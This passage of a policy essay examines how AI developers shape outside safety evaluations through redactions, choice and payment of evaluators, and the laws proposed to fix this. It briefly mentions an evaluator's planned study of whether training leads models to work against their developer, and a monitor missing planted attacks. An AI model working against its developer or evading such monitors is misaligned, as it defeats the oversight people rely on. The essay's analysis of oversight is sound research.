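This check was missing a few months later, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's account relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out. Unlike a blacked-out passage, evidence that a developer never put into the report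 gives readers no sign that something is missing.

The largest redactions came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. At the top of the report, METR said that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

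These gaps limit what a reader can conclude. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. The published benchmark scores give an estimate of 1.9. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this estimate can fall to 1.1 or rise to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration. The published scores alone aren't enough to answer a sceptic who prefers that figure, and METR can't show the sceptic the rest of what it saw.

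Readers lose more from the redactions when they try to assess METR's forecast. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Without the details that led METR to revise its view, outsiders can't tell which version was right.

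METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its own team did not fully agree about the pace of progress. This disagreement is useful to readers because it shows that the hidden evidence doesn't settle the matter even for people who have seen it.

Even so, METR's freedom to publish its conclusions allowed it to correct Anthropic's public account. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from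 one of the leading indicators in the private report.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, METR would have needed the developer's written approval to publish either criticism.

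The release of the finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before doesn't show that the company will allow all bad news to be published. The finding might alarm regulators but please investors, and *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is better evidence of METR's freedom, because it is hard to see who at Anthropic would have welcomed it.

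### Publishing from inside the companies

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Under its agreement with the METR employees now working in its offices, it can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is more useful to readers than a notice that something is missing, because they also learn whether the evaluator thinks the developer had a good reason to remove it.

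Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI, one on whether training encourages models to work against their developer and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will state its methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that outsiders may still find it difficult to check how Apollo reached those conclusions.

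Apollo can check this promise more easily than the similar one about access. If OpenAI asks it to cut a paragraph from its report, Apollo knows what the paragraph contains and can judge whether a competitor or an attacker could use it.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in an official statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about what they have learned informally.

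There is a case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark they make. An attestation also commits the company to a statement that would be embarrassing, and perhaps legally risky, if it were false. But companies are often reluctant to confirm the facts that evaluators most need to learn from staff.

A refusal to attest is also weak evidence. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a safeguard was switched off for a week, and Apollo thinks the employee is as likely to be right as wrong. If OpenAI refuses to attest to 80% of unwelcome statements that are true and to all that are false, its refusal lowers the chance that the employee was right only from 50% to 44%. Refusing protects the company because it reveals little about whether the statement is true.

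The rule would work better if OpenAI had to confirm the statement, deny it or openly decline to answer. If it still declined to answer about 80% of the true statements, but declined on only 10% of the false ones and denied the others, a refusal would raise the chance that the employee was right to 89%. Readers would benefit only if Apollo could describe its question, at least in general terms.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one such model. The complete, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a bad result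 about an internal model should reach people with some authority over the company, but the public won't see it.

A blanket ban like this distorts the public record less than a ban on publishing bad results would. Transluce must stay silent about an internal model whatever it finds, so its silence is not evidence that the model is safe or dangerous. But OpenAI decides which models stay internal. Even if it never blocks a report, the published results will again be mostly passes if it releases the models that do well and keeps the others for its own staff.

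Before starting their assessments, Apollo and Transluce announced what they planned to examine and how long the work would take. If a report is very late or never appears, people will ask why. OpenAI has therefore accepted more pressure to allow publication than it would face under a secret agreement with the same redaction clauses.

### What readers must take on trust

Readers can check an evaluator's work even if some documents stay private. Shlegeris distinguishes reports that state a plain fact, which readers can't verify but can reason about, from reports that state only a conclusion drawn from private facts. A reader who believes that "the monitor missed 12 of 100 planted attacks" can decide whether 12 is too many, but "we saw the results and consider the monitor adequate" leaves that decision to the evaluator. Redactions often remove the facts from a report and leave only the conclusion.

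Readers of an evaluator's conclusion have to trust that the developer gave the evaluator true and complete information, that the evaluator reasoned well, and that it wasn't too lenient. Publishing the evidence helps with all three, because other experts can look for errors. When the evidence is redacted, readers have to rely more on the evaluator, so its stake in the verdict matters more.

In the earlier example, if readers think an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to turn half of its fails into passes, a pass they can't check leaves an 8.1% chance of danger. If the evaluator publishes its evidence and outside experts would expose 80% of the passes that should have been fails, a pass that nobody exposes leaves a 3.9% chance of danger. If heavy redactions mean that experts would expose only 20% of those passes, the chance is 7.1%, so publishing the remaining evidence achieves very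 little.

A statement that the developer redacted important evidence lets readers know which figure to use, though it doesn't bring the 7.1% back down to 3.9%. If half of all reports were heavily redacted and readers couldn't tell which ones, they would put the chance of danger at about 5.5% after any pass. They would trust the redacted reports too much and the complete ones too little, and a developer that allowed full publication would get no credit for it. METR avoids this by putting a redaction summary at the top of a report, provided it judges correctly which gaps are important.

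An evaluator could further limit the damage that redactions do to its credibility by stating how the hidden evidence affected its conclusions. A statement such as "The redacted material made us think progress was faster than the published figures suggest" would warn readers that the visible evidence understates the problem, without revealing technical details a rival could copy. It would also expose a developer that had removed mainly unfavourable facts. Readers would still depend on the evaluator's honesty, but not on the developer's choice of what to leave in.

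In Shlegeris's classification, the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI also rest on private evidence, but here the evaluator is withholding it. A developer that disputes a failing result can reasonably complain that it can't check questions it has never seen. Here too, the solution is to describe what is missing and how much the verdict depends on it.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

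Some redactions protect the public, such as those that hide an unfixed flaw in a safeguard or customers' private information. In principle, these cause little trouble, because an evaluator can usually publish its main finding without the sensitive detail. It can say that it broke a safeguard in six hours without explaining how, or report the number of incidents without naming the customers involved. It can also publish the details of a flaw once the developer has fixed it.

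Information that would help rivals is harder to deal with. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that evaluators may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risks. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that METR was worried about.

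That is a serious argument, and someone who fears rapid AI progress should find it more persuasive than most. But it justifies withholding some of the missing information more than the rest. A description of the methods that doubled a company's pace would be very valuable to a competitor. A more precise estimate of the pace would usually be less valuable, unless the breakdown revealed which part of the work had improved. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The case for hiding those estimates is weaker, and they are what the public most needs to judge how much time it has.

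McCandlish also said that the information was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both supported redaction, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the safety argument alone would have been enough. A better test of the company's motives would be whether it allows evaluators to publish facts that are embarrassing but safe to disclose. Anthropic allowed METR to report that the August risk report had understated the acceleration, which counts in its favour.

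The number of redactions is a poor guide to whether a company is hiding bad news. Suppose two companies each have an assessment with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts. If the first redacts 30% of the favourable facts and 60% of the unfavourable ones, a redacted fact has a 67% chance of being unfavourable. If the second redacts 80% and 90%, the chance is only 53%. The second company's readers see much less evidence, but it is only slightly more slanted, with two favourable facts for every unfavourable one, compared with seven for every four at the first company. Readers should therefore discount the visible evidence by about the same amount in both cases, even though each redaction in the second report is less likely to hide an unfavourable fact.

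A developer can address some of this suspicion by letting someone who isn't a competitor read the full version. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will read Transluce's full findings, and METR read the unredacted text when it judged Anthropic's redactions in 2025. A reader from outside both the developer and the evaluator would be more convincing than either, because a board committee has ties to the company, and so does an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

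Redactions could also expire once the reason for them no longer applies, since secrets lose their value with time. METR proposed in October that developers allow timely publication of assessments, along with private interviews with staff. Delay matters more when progress is fast. About three months passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's correction of it, and if METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made about six months of progress at the old rate in that time. At that pace, the two-year limit in OpenAI's contract excerpts would span four years of progress at the old rate, and by the end of it the finding would probably concern a model that nobody uses any more.

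## Rules for choosing, licensing and supervising evaluators

At the end of 2026, AI developers still choose their outside evaluators, pay most of those that accept money and decide what to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give up some of this control, but they can let the agreements lapse. A law could make these limits on developers permanent. It would make verdicts more credible if it reduced what evaluators stand to lose by reporting a failure, or increased the penalties for hiding one.

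### What each rule changes

If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, a developer that dislikes a verdict can't switch to another evaluator. In the earlier examples, an evaluator with five equal clients and a 10% chance of exposure gained by hiding a fail, because reporting it could lose a client that supplied 20% of its income. Outside assignment removes that threat, though the evaluator may then try to please whoever assigns the work.

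Rotating evaluators also reduces the incentive to give a client a false pass. An evaluator that must give up a client in three years loses only three years' income if the client leaves early. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth about 2.4 times the yearly profit from the client, compared with nine times for a client the evaluator could keep forever. The client would then have to supply 37% of the evaluator's profit, rather than 10%, before a false pass became profitable. The drawback is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

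Banning evaluators from selling other services to the clients they evaluate stops a client from becoming too valuable through consulting. A rule can also directly limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An evaluator that earned its income equally from five AI developers would get 20% from each, so the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. But under a 25% limit, a false pass could still be profitable if the chance of exposure were below 25%.

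Random rechecks raise the chance that a false pass is exposed. If a second team rechecks one in five verdicts from the evaluator with five equal clients, and a recheck always reveals the truth, the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 28% and a false pass is no longer profitable. If rechecks catch only half of the false passes they examine, the chance is 19%, just short of the 20% needed, and the second team would have to recheck more than 22% of verdicts.

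These calculations assume that exposure ends the evaluator's business. Customers might forgive an evaluator or never hear what it did, but a regulator can still close it down by revoking its licence. That threat is weaker if there are so few qualified evaluators that the regulator needs all of them.

Liability for false verdicts makes evaluators pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others, but it can easily be set too high. A model that passes the honest test still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If one dangerous model in five caused $1 billion of damage and the evaluator had to cover it all, each pass would cost the evaluator $5.4 million on average, while Brundage and colleagues put the price of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000. Evaluators would refuse the work, or accept it knowing that they would go bankrupt before paying. Punishing false statements and careless work makes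 more sense, because an honest evaluator can avoid both even when its test gives the wrong answer.

Evaluators learn more from a company's staff when those staff are protected. In the earlier example, fear of dismissal cut the evaluator's chance of hearing about a problem from 88% to 33%. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI from September 2025, protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so the law would have done little for an employee who got into trouble over contact with them, as Balesni and Korbak did at OpenAI. Legislators could fix this by adding licensed evaluators to the list.

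### Standards from the evaluators themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum recommends its voluntary standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 should not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The developer can still choose and pay the evaluator, and a contract standard can't force anyone to act on an unfavorable verdict. The evaluator may also hope for another contract, so the disclosure should state how much of its income comes from the developer.

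*Frontier AI Auditing* is more ambitious. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", each with deeper access and stricter rules on independence than the one before:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | Main rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, through an interface, with limited internal information, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts |
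| AAL-2 | Internal documents, samples of test logs and staff interviews, for several months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, varied income, published terms |
| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4 | Everything, including hardware, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams |

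Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it can't detect deliberate concealment. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests and can therefore detect whether the developer publishes only its best results.

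The rules on independence are loosest at AAL-1, where the auditor also takes most of the developer's statements on trust. This keeps basic audits cheap and lets small organisations carry them out, but a friendly auditor and a developer that discloses information selectively could together mislead the public. Readers who know what AAL-1 means can recognise this risk from the label, but many others will notice only that somebody audited the model.

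The detailed rules make some allowance for the shortage of experts. A lead auditor may not directly own shares in the developer, but other team members may if they disclose them. People who recently left the developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. The public may get only a redacted report, while the developer's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full one. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst.

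Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would change incentives more than another disclosure rule would, because it could inspect audits and find bad ones before a disaster revealed them.

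Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if audits became normal. That is a reason for caution about the paper's claim that AI needs many more audits, but less of a reason to doubt its conflict rules, which would restrict what auditors may sell. Apollo, for instance, wants to sell monitoring software to developers, and the paper calls for strict boundaries between auditing and other services.

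The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. The industry also faces a deadline then, but it is for companies to hire their own auditors.

### Europe, California and the White House Accord

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose a "systemic" risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The developer may do without outsiders if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

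The second exception is understandable when evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators refuse. An offer of four days' work with little access might attract nobody. The Code calls for appropriate access but doesn't define it, so a developer could argue that its offer was reasonable.

Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator, and the clause doesn't require anyone else to pay. The developer sends any available outside reports to the EU's AI Office with its own report on the model, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It has to weigh a bad verdict, but the verdict doesn't automatically stop a release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand safeguards, restrict a model or impose a fine. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, which takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer,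 but only in cases the Commission decides to investigate.

California's SB 53 is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and to report how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't itself require them to hire any. A developer that used no outside assessors would have to disclose that, and readers could draw their own conclusions, as they do when a customary test is missing.

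The White House Accord of September 2026 commits companies to outside auditing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

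Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, agree the fee and define the task. The board committee is the only reader the accord guarantees. Its members may be more willing than managers to hear bad news, especially if they could be liable for ignoring it. But they also owe a duty to shareholders, who may want the product released.

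The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but according to Reuters their minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. This timetable is awkward because the companies will already know who will check them when they settle the standards. Publishing each auditor's contract would let outsiders see whether the auditor has been given a serious task.

### Bills in Congress

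The bills in Congress go further because they would attach legal consequences to a verdict. None had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It contains two kinds of outside check.

The first is a yearly audit for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract might not. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own safety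 framework, so a developer with a lax framework could get a good report, though federal minimum requirements would limit how lax the framework could be.

The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each must retain a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for models that only the developer's staff use. The verifier has a right of access to unredacted records and staff, and must describe any important limit on that access. At least every six months, it reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore has no official chance to soften a report before the government reads it, though the rule doesn't prohibit the developer and verifier from talking beforehand.

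If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary can then suspend work on the model or its use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. A failing verdict would therefore be expensive for the developer, which makes the verdict more useful but also gives the developer more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

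The bill guards against leniency mainly by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is when the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to carry it out. This rule discourages verifiers from hiding faults, but it also gives them a reason to report every fault they can imagine, and the government would learn little from a list of 50 possible weaknesses about which ones matter. Requiring verifiers to estimate how likely and how harmful each weakness is would make their reports more informative.

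The bill has changed since July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reports, while Trahan's revised version, outlined on 19 November, would let stronger state laws stand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

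Hashim and colleagues compare it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

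Anthropic has been promoting its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take fees from the developers they assess, as long as the fees didn't depend on the outcome. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could halt the model. A company or a president would find it harder to influence a judge than a commerce secretary, though a court hearing could take too long in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious stake in the rules for its own evaluators, even though the draft would bind it more tightly than current law does.

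| Measure | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who is sure to see the report | What can follow a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Usually the developer | EU's AI Office, within confidentiality limits | Commission may restrict the model or impose a fine |
| White House Accord | Developer | Usually the developer | Committee of the developer's board | Voluntary repairs |
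| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Commerce Department and developer | Suspension if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably the developer, from registered evaluators | Developer | Commerce Department, if the risk is imminent | A judge may halt the model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government | Government | Government | Commerce secretary may block the model |

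Only the SAFE AI Act prevents developers from choosing their own evaluators. The other measures mostly regulate what evaluators must do after developers have chosen them.

### Can licensed verifiers compete without becoming lenient?

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers come from an idea that Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. Governments would decide what outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar scheme. As Scholl describes the common plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets safety standards and licenses verifiers, and a developer that opts in and wins a verifier's approval gets some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients fall short of the standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark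 would also let private regulators impose their own penalties, but Fathom's version leaves this out. Without that power, a verifier's only strong response to a client that won't comply is to drop it and lose the income.

Supporters say competition will improve the science of testing. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't fix one method in law. Verifiers can refine their methods, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. This flexibility is an advantage while nobody knows how to test a model properly, since a method written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028.

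Scholl instead expects licensed verifiers to compete for developers' business by approving models quickly and at a low price, and so to do only the minimum that the government requires. Credit rating agencies also had government approval before the 2008 financial crisis, and when one refused a top rating, banks took their business to a more compliant agency. The penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain.

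Scholl thinks customers won't necessarily correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because their own property could burn, but a company that buys an AI model may bear little of the harm the model does. It may even see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer focuses on useful features.

The threat of losing a licence is only a partial answer to Scholl because it, like the threat to a reputation, deters little when discovery is late or unlikely.

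Verifiers can compete for assignments from the regulator instead of contracts from developers. The regulator could assign verifiers by lottery and give the more accurate ones more tickets or higher fees. Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop developers from shopping around but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Under this system, verifiers would still have a reason to compete. Gujarat's reform combined random assignment with bonuses for accuracy, and false reports fell sharply.

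Accuracy is harder to measure in AI, but regulators could measure part of it with planted faults. A regulator could give two verifiers the same 20 small models, ten of them with a hidden fault. If the first verifier flagged nine faulty models and one sound one, and the second flagged six faulty models and one sound one, the first should get more assignments. A verifier that flagged all 20 would find every fault but should get no assignments, because its verdicts wouldn't distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Competition of this kind rewards better methods without rewarding leniency. It can't show how good a verifier is at finding dangers that nobody has thought to plant, or at judging a company's overall risk, so regulators would also need to recheck real verdicts.

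No measure in the table includes such a lottery. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its licensed verifier, and the main deterrent is the loss of a licence after a failure. Scholl's objection is therefore strong against the bill as introduced, but weaker against licensed private verifiers in general.

### Government evaluators

Government evaluators take no fee from the developer, and a law could give them access that the developer can't withdraw. A Senate bill from autumn 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. In September 2026, senators from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies'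 products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested at the time that existing powers were enough.

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has none of these powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has strong technical staff but that neither the companies nor other parts of the government have to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government imposed export controls on them, yet its results apparently had little influence on the decision. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Such a review may still inform the public, but only if the evaluator can publish it.

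CAISI has already come under political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Even an evaluator that is entirely independent of developers isn't independent of superiors who can dismiss its head and withhold its reports.

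This kind of bias may favour one company and hurt another. If a government evaluator is lenient with a company the president likes and harsh with one the president dislikes, readers should discount the passes it gives the first and the fails it gives the second. They therefore need to know how the administration views each developer. They have some evidence about Anthropic, which the Trump administration banned from the Pentagon in February 2026.

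Hiring from the companies creates a second difficulty. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that the companies employ most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. A government that hires such people takes on the same personal ties as a private evaluator. Burns's removal shows that past employment can also make an evaluator an easy political target.

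Better funding and connections may make up for some of an evaluator's missing powers. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and its findings feed into the work of regulators and security agencies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The comparison can't separate the effects of money and political support, and a foreign state evaluator has less reason than an American one to protect American companies.

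A law could protect a government evaluator's independence by giving its head a fixed term, requiring it to publish its findings within a set time, and letting it redact only for stated reasons. These protections would matter more under the SAFE AI Act than under a bill that relies on private verifiers, because the Act would give great power to the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI.

A regulator could also use both kinds of evaluator, because different people put pressure on them. Suppose a private verifier and a government evaluator each report half of their fails as passes, for unrelated reasons, and their test errors are independent. A model that passes both has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 12.6% after one such pass and 2.7% after a single pass from an honest evaluator. The second verdict adds much less if the same pressure reaches both evaluators, which could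 happen if the department that licenses the private verifier also employs the government's evaluators.
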